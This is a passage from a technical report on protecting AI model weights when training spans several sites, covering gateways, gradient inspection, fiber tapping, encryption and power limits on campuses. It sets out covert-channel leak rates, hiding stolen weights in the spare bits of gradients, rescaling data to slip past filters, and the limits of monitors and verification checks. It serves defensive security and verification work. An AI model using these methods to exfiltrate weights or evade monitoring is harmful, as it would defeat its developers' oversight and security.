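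Packets can also carry hidden information in their headers or timing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that removes most of this information. The gateway overwrites header fields that a sender could otherwise choose freely, fills padding with zeros, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if the gateway merely buffered packets for 10 milliseconds at a time, an attacker on a 100-gigabit link could still signal about 19 bits per interval by varying the number of packets.

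That is about 1.9 kilobits per second. An 8-terabit model would take more than a century to leak at that rate, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than a second. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more data, so Cankaya and colleagues would fix both the number and the order of packets. This should be easier on a training link, which may have a few permanent connections, than on a link that serves thousands of customers.

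The amount of equipment needed depends on the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues cite a similar device that handled 100 gigabits per second, although their own simulation ran at only about 39 megabits per second. With 100-gigabit devices, a 4-gigabit-per-second link would need one, and a link carrying 1.6 terabits per second for synchronization at every step would need at least 16.

### Why inspecting gradients reveals little

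A packet with the right address, length and timing can still contain any data. Filters for text can at least use the structure of text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that look for long strings of numbers or measure how unlikely a text is according to another model, but notes that even these can miss a careful attacker.

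Gradients look like long lists of arbitrary numbers, as do compressed or encrypted weights, and they have no grammar or meaning that a filter could check. An inspector could compare the average size and spread of the numbers with those in earlier exchanges. This would probably catch a crude attempt to disguise stolen weights as gradients, but a careful thief could rescale the stolen data to match.

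The number format can also leave a lot of room for hidden data. In Google's test, exchanging 4-bit numbers barely affected the model's error, which implies that roughly 12 of the usual 16 bits contribute almost nothing to training. An attacker could in principle fill those bits with 12 terabits of other data in a single exchange of a trillion-weight model, and the run would continue almost normally. Sending 4-bit numbers removes most of that room, which makes the link easier to police as well as saving bandwidth. Hidden data is mainly a concern if an attacker can read the traffic in transit or controls a machine at the far end that has no access to the weights.

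Inspection also requires unencrypted data. Cankaya and colleagues would normally place their gateway inside the data center, after incoming traffic has been decrypted. On a training link, an inspection device placed there would see every update to the model, and a flaw in it could expose the data the encryptors are meant to protect.

In another proposed design, the device handles only encrypted traffic, and the operator stores the keys so that a checker can decrypt samples later. This keeps the plaintext away from the device. However, anyone who recorded the traffic on the fiber and later stole the keys could read the whole exchange, so the operator would have to guard old keys as carefully as the model weights.

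### Hashes and recomputed samples

Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for international agreements on AI, under which an inspector might need evidence that a data center ran only the work its owner declared. The inspector should get this evidence without seeing the owner's secrets. The process has four steps:

1. A network tap, which is a device that copies passing traffic, computes a hash of each group of packets. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the data changes.
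2. The tap sends only the hashes to the inspector, and the owner stores the original data.
3. The inspector later picks some hashes at random, and the owner has to submit the matching data to a sealed checking facility.
4. The facility confirms that the data match the hashes and reruns the computation to see whether it produces the same result.

If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the inspector checks $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

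$$P = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96 percent chance of catching an owner who falsified one record in a thousand. That chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so the method suits very large amounts of traffic.

An AI company could use the same equipment to look for intruders in its own network. By comparing hashes from taps at both sites, it could check whether anyone had changed, removed or added data on the way. This would not detect an eavesdropper who had put a splitter on the cable, because copying the light does not alter the data that arrives.

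Storing the data is feasible if synchronization is infrequent. At an average of 4 gigabits per second, a 90-day run produces about 3.9 petabytes in each direction, which is modest for a company with a gigawatt of computing equipment. For faster links, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so an inspector would need random samples or real-time processing.

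Recomputing the samples is much harder for gradients than for text. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues check a model's answers by running the same model again with the same random seed and measuring how plausible each token is. A checker can pick a single answer and test it with little compute. They estimate that this check makes stealing weights by hiding them in the answers more than 200 times slower, so stealing a one-terabyte model through about a terabyte of outgoing traffic a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

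Each number in a gradient depends on every token in the batch, so checking one number can take nearly as much computation as recomputing the entire gradient. With DiLoCo, each exchange may summarize a hundred training steps. To make sampling practical, the site would have to record intermediate results, such as the gradient from each copy of the model at each step. The checker could then recompute a few of those results and spot-check the sums.

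*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya, offers two ways to monitor training. One is for an inspector to draw the monitored perimeter around the whole cluster used for a run. If the run spans two sites, the link between them would be inside the perimeter, where the taps would not examine it. The other is to tap the internal networks that carry gradients and checkpoints. Traffic there is so heavy that the taps would probably have to randomly sample the optical signal. The draft lists as an open question whether passive splitters work well enough at those signal speeds under realistic conditions.

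The checker also needs to reproduce the result exactly, because an attacker can hide data in small differences that the checker accepts. Computers round numbers at each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cankaya's draft would have the operator record the chip type, exact weights, software versions, batch sizes and division of work among the chips, so that the checker can repeat the calculation in the same order.

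For text, Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leftover room for hidden data at about 0.1 bits per token. Across 200,000 busy GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent for gradients. If it were also 0.1 bits per number, each exchange of a trillion numbers could hide 100 gigabits. Sending out an 8-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model would then take 80 exchanges, or about 22 hours at one exchange every 1,000 seconds.

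Even perfect checks might come too late to prevent a theft. Cankaya assumes a "covert adversary", such as a government that has signed an agreement and would suffer if caught cheating. Random checks can deter such a government because a single failed check exposes it. A state stealing a model may not care if the company finds out the next day, since it already has the weights. To prevent the theft, the company would have to hold each exchange until the checks finished, which would slow training, or make the link slow enough that staff could respond in time. The checking facility would also need the full weights to rerun the training steps, so someone could steal them from there too.

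### What AI companies say they do

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "egress bandwidth controls", which limit the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold model weights (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The company called these controls preliminary and more experimental than most of its other measures. The system can block traffic when it detects unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even an attacker who had compromised much of the company's network would find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed.

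Anthropic's controls in 2025 still depended partly on detection, unlike the hardware cap in the SL5 draft's *Prevent Exfiltration* rule. Anthropic gave no figure for its limits and did not discuss links between training sites, where terabytes of outgoing traffic would be normal. It also explicitly excluded determined state attackers from the threats its protections were meant to stop.

Anthropic wrote that its work on bandwidth controls had a more immediate benefit, because it forced the company to understand and govern how data leaves its internal systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It also said that it might eventually have to restrict weights and other key assets to air-gapped networks, and described the controls as a step toward that.

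Later research has looked for ways to lower the limits on text. One Anthropic employee co-wrote the 2025 work on checking a model's answers, and two co-wrote *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* in 2026. In the 2026 paper, a small model asks a larger one ten yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to improve its own response, so only ten bits have to leave the larger model's data center. On easier tests, the small model solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had first got wrong but a larger model had got right.

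Much of that gain came from the small model working through the problems again. On a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 23.3 percent with the larger model's help and 19.1 percent when it answered its own questions. In the same research, a model also shortened its answer before compressing it, which reduced it to about 3 percent of its original size. A company can use such methods to lower the cap on a site that sends out text, but not on a training link, because a gradient can't be paraphrased into something shorter that another site could use instead.

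OpenAI has said more publicly about where traffic goes than about its volume. A list of approved addresses, like the one in its 2024 research environment, would suit a link between two sites because the link has only one legitimate destination. The list would not stop a thief who had compromised the equipment at that destination or diverted the cable.

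## Whether encryption and dedicated fiber protect a long link against a state

A training link is usually fast enough to copy a whole model out, so its security depends mainly on the encryption at each end. Physical access to the fiber also matters, and companies tend to emphasize the fiber. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* describes the network between the Fairwater sites as a backbone for AI work that general cloud traffic does not share. This mostly helps performance. It also adds some security because fewer routers handle the data, fewer companies operate them, and another customer's mistake can't misdirect the traffic, but the cable still crosses hundreds of miles of unguarded land.

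### Who can touch the cable

Light fades as it travels through fiber, so operators install amplifiers in small unstaffed huts along the route, typically about every 80 kilometers. A link from Wisconsin to Atlanta, about 1,130 kilometers in a straight line, needs at least a dozen huts. Cable also comes on reels of a few kilometers, so crews have to splice it at perhaps 200 points. Someone with the right tools can reach individual fibers at any hut or splice.

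Whether a company owns or leases its link determines who has a legitimate reason to be at the cable and its huts. A company that owns its fiber picks the repair crews and can put its own locks and alarms on the huts, although other companies' cables may run through the same duct. A company that leases dark fiber (strands the owner has installed but does not use) supplies its own equipment at the ends, but the fiber's owner still repairs the cable and often houses the amplifiers. A leased wavelength is one color of light on a carrier's fiber. The carrier's equipment receives and retransmits the signal, so whoever controls that equipment may be able to copy the data without going near the cable. Converge Digest describes Microsoft's fiber as "owned and repurposed", but Microsoft does not appear to have published who controls each stretch between the two sites.

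A spy can tap a fiber without cutting it, because a sharp bend makes a little light leak out of the side. *Machine Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Optical Fiber Monitoring* (2022) describes commercially available clip-on devices that collect this light. It also describes an illegal tap, found on Verizon's network in 2003, that was meant to reveal a mutual fund company's results before publication.

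Operators look for taps with a reflectometer, which sends a pulse of light down the fiber and times the echoes. A tap that takes 1 percent of the light is easy to miss because it weakens the signal about as much as 200 meters of extra fiber would. *Eavesdropper localization for quantum and classical channels via nonlinear scattering* (2023) reports locating a 1 percent tap to within centimeters with a more sensitive laboratory method, but a commercial reflectometer could not reproduce the result. *Experimental demonstration of scalable quantum key distribution over a thousand kilometers* (2023) reports that reflectometry revealed a bend 1,035 kilometers away that took about 3 percent of the light. That experiment used a purpose-built line with no connectors and with amplifiers that let echoes return. Amplifiers on ordinary routes usually pass light in only one direction.

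Better sensors would still need time. Adhikari and Nötzel (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Eavesdropper Detection in Optical Fiber via Stimulated Brillouin Scattering*, calculate how many test pulses an operator needs to detect a tap. In simplified form,

$$k \propto \frac{\ln(1/\lambda)}{\rho^2 E}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the light that the tap takes, $E$ is the energy of each pulse, and $\lambda$ is the chance of missing the tap that the operator will accept. A tap one tenth as strong takes 100 times as many pulses to find. If detection took 100,000 pulses (an invented figure) and each needed 5.4 milliseconds to cross 700 miles, the spy would have nine minutes. In that time, a link running at 1.6 terabits per second carries 108 terabytes in each direction, or 54 times the size of a trillion-weight model at 16 bits per weight. It is therefore safest to assume that a state can record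 everything on the cable, and to rely on encryption to make the recording useless.

### What encryption hides and how fast it runs

An operator can encrypt traffic at three levels, and each leaves something for an eavesdropper to see:

| Level | What the device encrypts | What a tap still reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Optical | The continuous stream of bits on one wavelength, including the gaps between messages | That the link is running, and its speed |
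| Ethernet (MACsec) | The contents of each frame, including internet addresses | The hardware addresses of the devices at each end, and the size and timing of frames |
| IP (IPsec) | Each packet, including its internal addresses | The internet addresses of the two encryptors, and the size and timing of packets |

Optical encryption hides more than MACsec or IPsec, but it requires an unbroken light path or equipment along the way that relays the encrypted bits unchanged. Ordinary MACsec protects one hop at a time, so any switch in the middle must decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic. IPsec avoids that problem but is slower than the other two. A company with its own fiber or a leased wavelength needs no switches in the middle, so it can use either optical encryption or MACsec from end to end.

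The encryptors are even more important because many training clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine write directly into another's memory. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes that RDMA has no built-in encryption or authentication. Unless the company adds its own checks, a forged packet that gets past the encryptors reaches a network that does not verify who sent it.

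Commercial hardware is fast enough for any link discussed so far. Broadcom's Jericho4, a chip for the routers that connect data centers, handles 51.2 terabits per second, according to TechTarget's *Broadcom's Jericho4 boosts data center AI networking*. Computer Weekly reports that it supports MACsec encryption on every port at full speed. However, a router with this chip both routes and encrypts traffic, so an intruder who takes over the router can read the traffic before it is encrypted. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues instead calls for separate encryptors at the edge of each facility.

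Devices that meet NSA's stricter Type 1 standard for classified data are slower. ASDNews' *ViaSat Delivers 1st NSA-Certified Type 1 100 Gbps Ethernet* (2017) announced the first certified model for 100 gigabits per second. In 2022, NSA gave General Dynamics (2022) a contract to develop one for 400 gigabits per second. In *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions*, General Dynamics Mission Systems now advertises a chassis that holds two such modules and describes the modules as compliant with NSA's specification for Ethernet encryption, but does not say whether NSA has certified them. These are all Ethernet devices, and the fastest IP encryptor in the company's *Compare TACLANE Encryptors* runs at only 10 gigabits per second.

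With 400-gigabit devices, and ignoring the few bytes that encryption adds to each frame, a link would need the following at each end:

| Traffic in each direction | One layer | Two in series |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Gbit/s (trillion weights, 4 bits each, exchanged every 1,000 seconds) | 1 | 2 |
| 1.6 Tbit/s (trillion weights, 16 bits each, exchanged every ten seconds) | 4 | 8 |
| 13 Tbit/s (synchronization at every step of a faster, very large cluster) | 33 | 66 |
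| 400 Tbit/s (the stated capacity of Microsoft's entire AI network) | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Even 2,000 modules would fit in about 24 racks, since the General Dynamics chassis takes up one slot and a typical rack has 42. A company with gigawatt campuses could afford that, and no single link is likely to need that many. The requirement for two suppliers may be harder to meet. General Dynamics claimed in 2022 that its design was more than eight times faster than any other certified encryptor. If the second layer had to use 100-gigabit devices, the 13-terabit link would need 33 General Dynamics modules and 130 of the slower devices at each end. Thiergart and colleagues would also accept commercial devices that pass the FIPS 140-3 tests at Level 3, which widens the choice, but they leave open whether that standard is strong enough against the attacker they consider.

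### How attackers have gotten around encryption

The best-known recent attacks on communications networks compromised equipment rather than breaking encryption. Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, broke into nine US telecom carriers and stole call records and some law enforcement orders. The carriers included Verizon, Lumen and AT&T, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. InfoCom's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση που στόχευσε τις τηλεπικοινωνίες απειλεί πλέον 80 χώρες* (2025) reports that a joint warning by the FBI and allied agencies counted at least 200 American victims across many industries. Brett Leatherman of the FBI said the intruders had hidden ways back in, and that a system that was safe six months ago may not be safe now. Salt Typhoon typically targets the large routers at the core of a carrier's network and those that connect its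 customers, and ITPro's *Security expert warns Salt Typhoon is becoming 'more dangerous'* adds that it modifies them to keep long-term access.

An intruder in a carrier's router can copy or divert traffic that passes through it. If the customer has encrypted the traffic properly, the intruder gets only ciphertext. The Salt Typhoon intrusions are therefore a good reason to encrypt a link and keep carriers' routers out of its path, but they provide little evidence about whether the encryption would withstand an attack.

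Attacks on the systems that manage a company's links are more worrying. Many companies use a software-defined wide-area network (SD-WAN), in which a central controller configures the connections between offices and helps distribute encryption keys. In February 2026, Cisco disclosed a flaw that let attackers log in to its SD-WAN controllers without valid credentials. Help Net Security's *Threat actor leveraged Cisco SD-WAN zero-day since 2023 (CVE-2026-20127)* (2026) reports that one group had exploited it for at least three years. The group added a "rogue peer", a device that the network treated as legitimate, and eventually took full control. The US government ordered civilian agencies to find and patch every affected system.

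In October, *Inside KeyDrift* (2026), a report by Cisco's threat research group Talos, described how a second group used the same flaw. Its malware ran inside the controllers, read control messages after the controllers had decrypted them, and collected the keys that protected traffic at selected sites. The targets included space and satellite services, defense and aerospace technology, and policy research. Anyone with those keys and a recording of the traffic could read it, however strong the cipher. Talos found that the group's infrastructure overlaps considerably with a covert network belonging to Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state group. Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing “Silent Train” relay network* (2026) reports that Volt Typhoon used previously unknown flaws in several other companies' management products, and that the intruders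 sometimes erased the logs.

None of these groups needed to break a cipher. Public evidence doesn't rule out that a state could break one, but it suggests that stealing keys is easier.

A careful operator could avoid the particular weakness in these SD-WAN cases. Computer Weekly's *Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN users targeted in series of cyber attacks* reports that the organizations at greatest risk had management interfaces exposed to the internet. A training link with two fixed endpoints doesn't need an SD-WAN controller, and nobody should be able to reach its encryptors from outside.

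NSA's *Enterprise Gray Implementation Requirements Annex* (2019) gives stricter guidance on managing encrypted links between many sites. A firewall in front of the outer encryptor admits only encryption traffic addressed to that device. Management traffic between sites has its own two layers of encryption, and ordinary users' devices may not connect to the management network. By default, though, both layers rely on the same certificate authority, which vouches for each device's identity. An intruder who controlled it might be able to impersonate devices on both layers. NSA advises customers who want more security to set up a separate authority or use keys shared in advance between the two ends.

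With such rules in place, a state would probably attack through an administrator, a firmware update, or an encryptor it had altered before delivery. Those routes are slower and riskier, but the attacker defined for SL5 has the time and money to pursue them.

### Recorded traffic and traffic patterns

A state can also store encrypted traffic and try to decrypt it later. A large quantum computer would threaten mainly the public-key methods that devices commonly use to agree on a key. As far as anyone knows, the ciphers that protect the data would remain secure if their keys were long enough. MACsec leaves key management to the operator, as *Versatile Quantum-Safe Hybrid Key Exchange and Its Application to MACsec* (2025) explains. Devices can identify each other with certificates or a pre-shared key that staff install at both ends.

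Pre-shared keys avoid the quantum weakness, but the devices use them to protect the temporary keys they send each other. A spy who recorded all the traffic and later stole the pre-shared key could recover each temporary key and read the whole recording. The operator can limit the damage by replacing pre-shared keys often and destroying the old ones. Another solution is a hybrid key exchange, which combines a conventional method with one designed to resist quantum computers, so an attacker has to break both.

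Future decryption of recorded traffic is probably a smaller concern for weights than for diplomatic secrets. A model that leads the field today may be ordinary within a few years, so a thief who can't read it for a decade gains little. Training methods could keep their value for longer. A stolen key is a more urgent problem because a thief can use it to decrypt the recording while the model is still new.

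Synchronizing the sites less often makes the link cheaper to build and encrypt, but also much easier to record in full. At 1.6 terabits per second, a link carries about 17 petabytes a day in each direction. A spy can't store that in a roadside hut for long and would need a fast connection to take it elsewhere. If less frequent synchronization cuts the average to 4 gigabits per second, a day's traffic is 43 terabytes, which fits on two or three large hard drives.

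An eavesdropper without the key can still learn something from the pattern of the traffic. *ScaleAcross* (2026) describes training traffic as bursts that many machines send at once over long-lived connections. If a burst of 500 gigabytes crosses every 1,000 seconds, an observer can tell how often the sites synchronize and when a run stops. The observer can also estimate the model's size, but only roughly, because 500 gigabytes could be a trillion 4-bit numbers or 250 billion 16-bit numbers. Optical encryption hides these patterns, and so does filling the gaps between bursts with dummy data. Dedicated fiber has room for dummy data because nobody else needs the capacity.

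### Links that stop when an encryptor fails

An encryptor for secret data should "fail closed", meaning it stops all traffic when something goes wrong rather than letting data through unencrypted. This protects the model but can stop the training run.

This estimate also assumes that each device fails on average once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A link with one lane and two encryptors at each end has four devices in a row, and any of them can stop it. The chance of at least one failure in a 90-day run is about 8 percent. The 13-terabit link has 132 devices at its two ends, so the operator should expect about three failures in 90 days, each of which closes one of 33 lanes. Even a 3 percent loss of capacity may matter, because *ScaleAcross* notes that training traffic is sensitive to brief failures and uneven paths. Spare lanes would help but would add more devices to manage. Thiergart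 and colleagues list the design of such redundancy among their open questions.

When an encryptor fails and tens of thousands of expensive chips sit idle, an engineer has a strong reason to bypass it with a cable, so the company has to make that physically difficult and require a second person's approval.

A state that wanted to slow a rival down rather than steal from it could cut a long cable at any of hundreds of unguarded places, and encryption would not prevent this. *ML-based Anomaly Detection in Optical Fiber Monitoring* (2022) calls fiber breaks the largest single cause of service outages and notes that finding and repairing them takes time. A second cable on a different route would keep the training run going if the first were cut, but it would also double the length of fiber that someone could tap.

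### Hardened conduit over short distances

Over short distances, a company can protect the cable as well as the data with a protected distribution system, the hardened and alarmed conduit that governments use to carry unencrypted secrets. The SL5 draft requires one for any Weight Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted.

An alarm is useful only if a guard arrives in time. For rooms where secret material lies in the open, the draft adopts a government limit of five minutes. If the same limit applied to conduit and guards drove at 60 miles per hour, each guard post could cover five miles of cable in each direction. A 700-mile route would need 70 posts, staffed day and night. A 15-mile route, like those between some of Google's sites near Omaha, would need two. Conduit is therefore practical on a campus and conceivable across a metropolitan area, if the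 company can get the land rights, but not between Wisconsin and Atlanta.

### What would show whether a long link is safe

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether encryptors in series can protect a long link against a state. Judging from the attacks above, the answer depends less on the cipher or the cable than on the devices at the ends and the people who manage them. A convincing test would therefore let a government team attack a link running at the speed training requires, starting with a stolen administrator's account or a tampered firmware update. Outside specialists would also need to take apart both brands of encryptor and check whether they share chips, software or a source of random numbers.

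The NSA's history with encrypted links would be the most useful evidence, but most of it is presumably classified. If those links had run for a combined $n$ years without a compromise, the true rate would be below about $3/n$ per link per year, at 95 percent confidence. For 300 link-years, that is about 1 percent a year. This estimate counts only detected compromises, and it assumes that a state would attack an AI company's link no harder than it attacked the government's.

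The encryptors could become less critical if accelerators encrypted gradients themselves across the long link, as the SL5 draft already requires inside an enclave. An intruder who controlled both encryptors would then still find ciphertext, and would also have to extract keys from the chips. Thiergart and colleagues say that current commercial accelerators don't meet their requirements and that hardware security features take years to develop.

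## Whether one campus can supply enough power, and what confinement costs

A company that doesn't trust long encrypted links can confine each training run to one campus if the campus has enough power. In late 2026, the largest campuses have more than enough for any run with published figures, and campuses under construction should be large enough for a typical frontier run in 2028. By 2030, a single run may need more power than almost any planned campus could supply.

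### How campuses compare with training runs

People use "gigawatt" for three quantities that are easy to confuse. IT power is the capacity available to a site's computing hardware. Facility power also includes cooling and other overhead, which add 20 to 50 percent according to Epoch AI. Training-run power covers only the equipment training one model, which can be a small part of a site. For example, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) shares its Colossus 2 site in Memphis with Anthropic and the coding software company Cursor.

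The table shows some of the largest sites. The estimates for 2028 come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The last two rows describe a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is building for OpenAI. The campus's contracted size comes from Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio*. The facility figures include the 20 to 50 percent overhead.

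| Campus | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, late 2026 | 1.25 GW | 1.5–1.9 GW |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic), late 2026 | 1.04 GW | 1.2–1.6 GW |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI), late 2026 | 0.82 GW | 1.0–1.2 GW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft), 2028 | 2.26 GW | 2.7–3.4 GW |
| New Carlisle, 2028 | 1.93 GW | 2.3–2.9 GW |
| Ohio, initial contract | 4.25 GW | 5.1–6.4 GW |
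| Ohio, with the option to expand | 8 GW | 9.6–12 GW |

Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Colossus 2's IT power could therefore plausibly be from 0.9 to 1.7 gigawatts.

Estimates for training runs usually refer to peak facility power. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by EPRI (the electric power industry's research institute) and Epoch AI, put frontier runs at 100 to 150 megawatts each in August 2025 and projected 1 to 2 gigawatts by 2028 and more than 4 by 2030. Epoch AI estimates 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs in 2030, based on growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. At those rates, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would need roughly 290 to 620 megawatts. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest run in Epoch AI's model database at just over 100 megawatts as of August 2026, but companies don't publish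 enough to estimate the power of every run.

Even at 620 megawatts, a run would use less than half of Colossus 2's power. Fairwater Wisconsin should have enough power for a run of 1 to 2 gigawatts in 2028, if its users are willing to give most of the site to one model. For 2030, only the Ohio campus clearly exceeds the low end of the forecast, and even its full 8 gigawatts of IT power would not meet the high end. The forecast doesn't model whether anyone could supply that much power, so actual runs may be smaller.

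If "facility" in the SL5 draft's Weight Enclave rule meant a single building rather than a campus, one facility would stop being able to supply enough power much sooner. Colossus 2 is due to reach about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power with three buildings, or roughly 510 megawatts each. A building that size could power the runs EPRI described in 2025, but not the ones it expects in 2028.

### What limits the size of a campus

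Grid connections are the usual bottleneck. In its study of a 10-gigawatt training run, Epoch AI reports that US requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Utilities also hesitate to build lines and plants for one very large customer that might go bankrupt. Even the highest-capacity transmission corridors in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. The country's largest power plant can generate about 7 gigawatts, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

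A campus could connect to the grid sooner if it agreed to use less power when demand peaks. Research that Epoch AI cites found that the grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers that throttled their chips for 22 hours a year. The grid operator would need a way to tell a campus when to cut back, which would add another connection to an isolated site.

Many developers plan to generate their own power. Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid generation when it wrote its study, but Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposals are now for multi-gigawatt campuses planned to run entirely on their own power.

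Gas turbines are quick to install. Ostrovsky notes that xAI used them to bring a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. Approval can take longer than installation, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests that this may be why xAI put the turbines for its Colossus 2 site just across the state line in Mississippi. Turbines also pollute. Near the company's first Memphis data center, researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, spiked after the turbines arrived. A gigawatt-scale campus also needs a large gas pipeline.

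The Ohio campus faces most of these limits. AP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026) reports that the government's plan, announced in March 2026, was for a 10-gigawatt data center on the site of a former uranium enrichment plant, with 9.2 gigawatts of new gas generation. The US Department of Energy says $33.3 billion in Japanese funding will pay for the gas plants. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, mostly through the local utility's existing equipment. Capacity beyond that depends on new power plants and transmission lines.

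WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* reports that the first phase of the gas plant will generate about 6 gigawatts and that the data center will grow to about 8 gigawatts within five years. The first phase would barely cover the initial contract, because 4.25 gigawatts of IT power would need 5.95 gigawatts in total with 40 percent overhead. To reach 8 gigawatts by late 2031, the campus would have to grow tenfold in about three years.

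The developer also needs permission to fill in 417 streams and 16 wetlands, according to *OpenAI's Ohio data center could fill in 417 streams and 16 wetlands* (Forlini, 2026). The state's environmental agency has scheduled an information session for January 13, 2027. Some residents want to stop such projects altogether. In March, a group filed a petition for a statewide vote on amending the Ohio constitution to ban very large data centers, and the campaign group Conserve Ohio wants a limit of 25 megawatts per site. In a poll of 1,000 likely Ohio voters, 75 percent said they would oppose a data center in their own community.

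This kind of opposition doesn't clearly favor either one campus or many. A limit of 25 megawatts would also rule out sites a tenth the size of today's large campuses, and a company that spreads a training run over many towns gives more people a chance to object.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run

Epoch AI studied whether a company that couldn't get 10 gigawatts in one place could use many smaller sites instead. Its example has 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, each near an existing gas plant with about 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber would connect them.

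The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains for 100 days, synchronizing at every step. The study chose this as a hard case, since reinforcement learning and the generation of training data are easier to spread out. The calculation goes as follows:

1. A batch contains 1.1 billion tokens, and the 23 sites together need about 4.8 seconds to process it.
2. To lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent, the sites have to synchronize in under 250 milliseconds.
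3. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the whole ring.
4. Sending 72 trillion 16-bit gradients takes about 190 milliseconds more if each link carries 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second in each direction.

The total, about 220 milliseconds, is within the limit. In the worst case, with no computing during the exchange, the run would take 105 days instead of 100. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, including $290 million for fiber and its installation and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers, excluding AI chips. Epoch AI also cites Nvidia's training of a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart, though that was a test rather than a full training run.

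These costs don't include protecting the links against a state. With the 400-gigabit encryptors described earlier, each end of a link would need 15,000 devices for one layer of encryption and 30,000 for two. Each site links to two neighbors, so with two layers it would need 60,000 encryptors. At the density assumed earlier, these would fill about 710 racks, almost half as many as the 1,530 racks of AI servers at the smallest site. The whole ring would have about 1.4 million encryptors, and about 14 would fail every hour at the failure rate assumed earlier.

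A company could avoid this by encrypting inside its routers, which are much faster, or by synchronizing less often. But encrypting in the routers gives up the separate encryptors that the SL5 draft requires, and nobody has tested less frequent synchronization at anything like this scale. So a run spread this widely probably can't be secured cheaply with current equipment, even though spreading it may itself be cheap.

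Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first and to spread runs out only when they can't get enough power in one place. Long links add points of failure, and a network across several states needs many permits. A single campus can also run training methods that exchange too much data for long links. Above 10 gigawatts, Epoch AI expects companies to connect sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Until then, companies have commercial reasons to keep each run on one campus, as the Weight Enclave rule requires.

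### What a developer loses by confining a run

Suppose a developer has four campuses with identical chips, each with 1 gigawatt of IT power, and wants to finish a run in 90 days. Confining the run to one campus makes no difference if the run needs only 1 gigawatt. If it would have used a larger share $s$ of $n$ equal campuses, the confined run takes $ns$ times as long:

| Share of all four campuses | IT power | Length when confined | Computation done if the run stops after 90 days |
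|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 GW | 90 days | 100% |
| 33% | 1.33 GW | 120 days | 75% |
| 50% | 2 GW | 180 days | 50% |
| 100% | 4 GW | 360 days | 25% |

The table leaves out the few days that a spread-out run loses to synchronization.

Epoch AI estimates that AI companies split their power roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, which would correspond to the second row and a delay of 30 days. But training's share can rise well above this average during a single large run. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If research takes two thirds of all computing, a quarter of it is about 17 percent of the year's total. A company that did all of that in one 90-day run would need about two thirds of the capacity of its four campuses, and the same run confined to one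 campus would take about eight months.

The main loss from confining the run to one campus is time. Computing capacity isn't wasted, because 1 gigawatt for 120 days does as much work as 1.33 gigawatts for 90. The developer uses the other three campuses for the experiments and customer traffic that would have shared the first. Those campuses can also train less sensitive models, prepare data and, after the run, serve the finished model from copies that couriers deliver.

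The developer could instead keep to 90 days and train a smaller model. Computing power for frontier training grows four to five times a year, so a run with half the planned computation would be about the size of a frontier run five to six months earlier. Finishing the full run would take only three extra months. Extending the run therefore looks better than shrinking it, but a longer run also commits the developer to a design while research advances. EPRI expects the length of runs to grow by only 10 to 20 percent a year for this reason.

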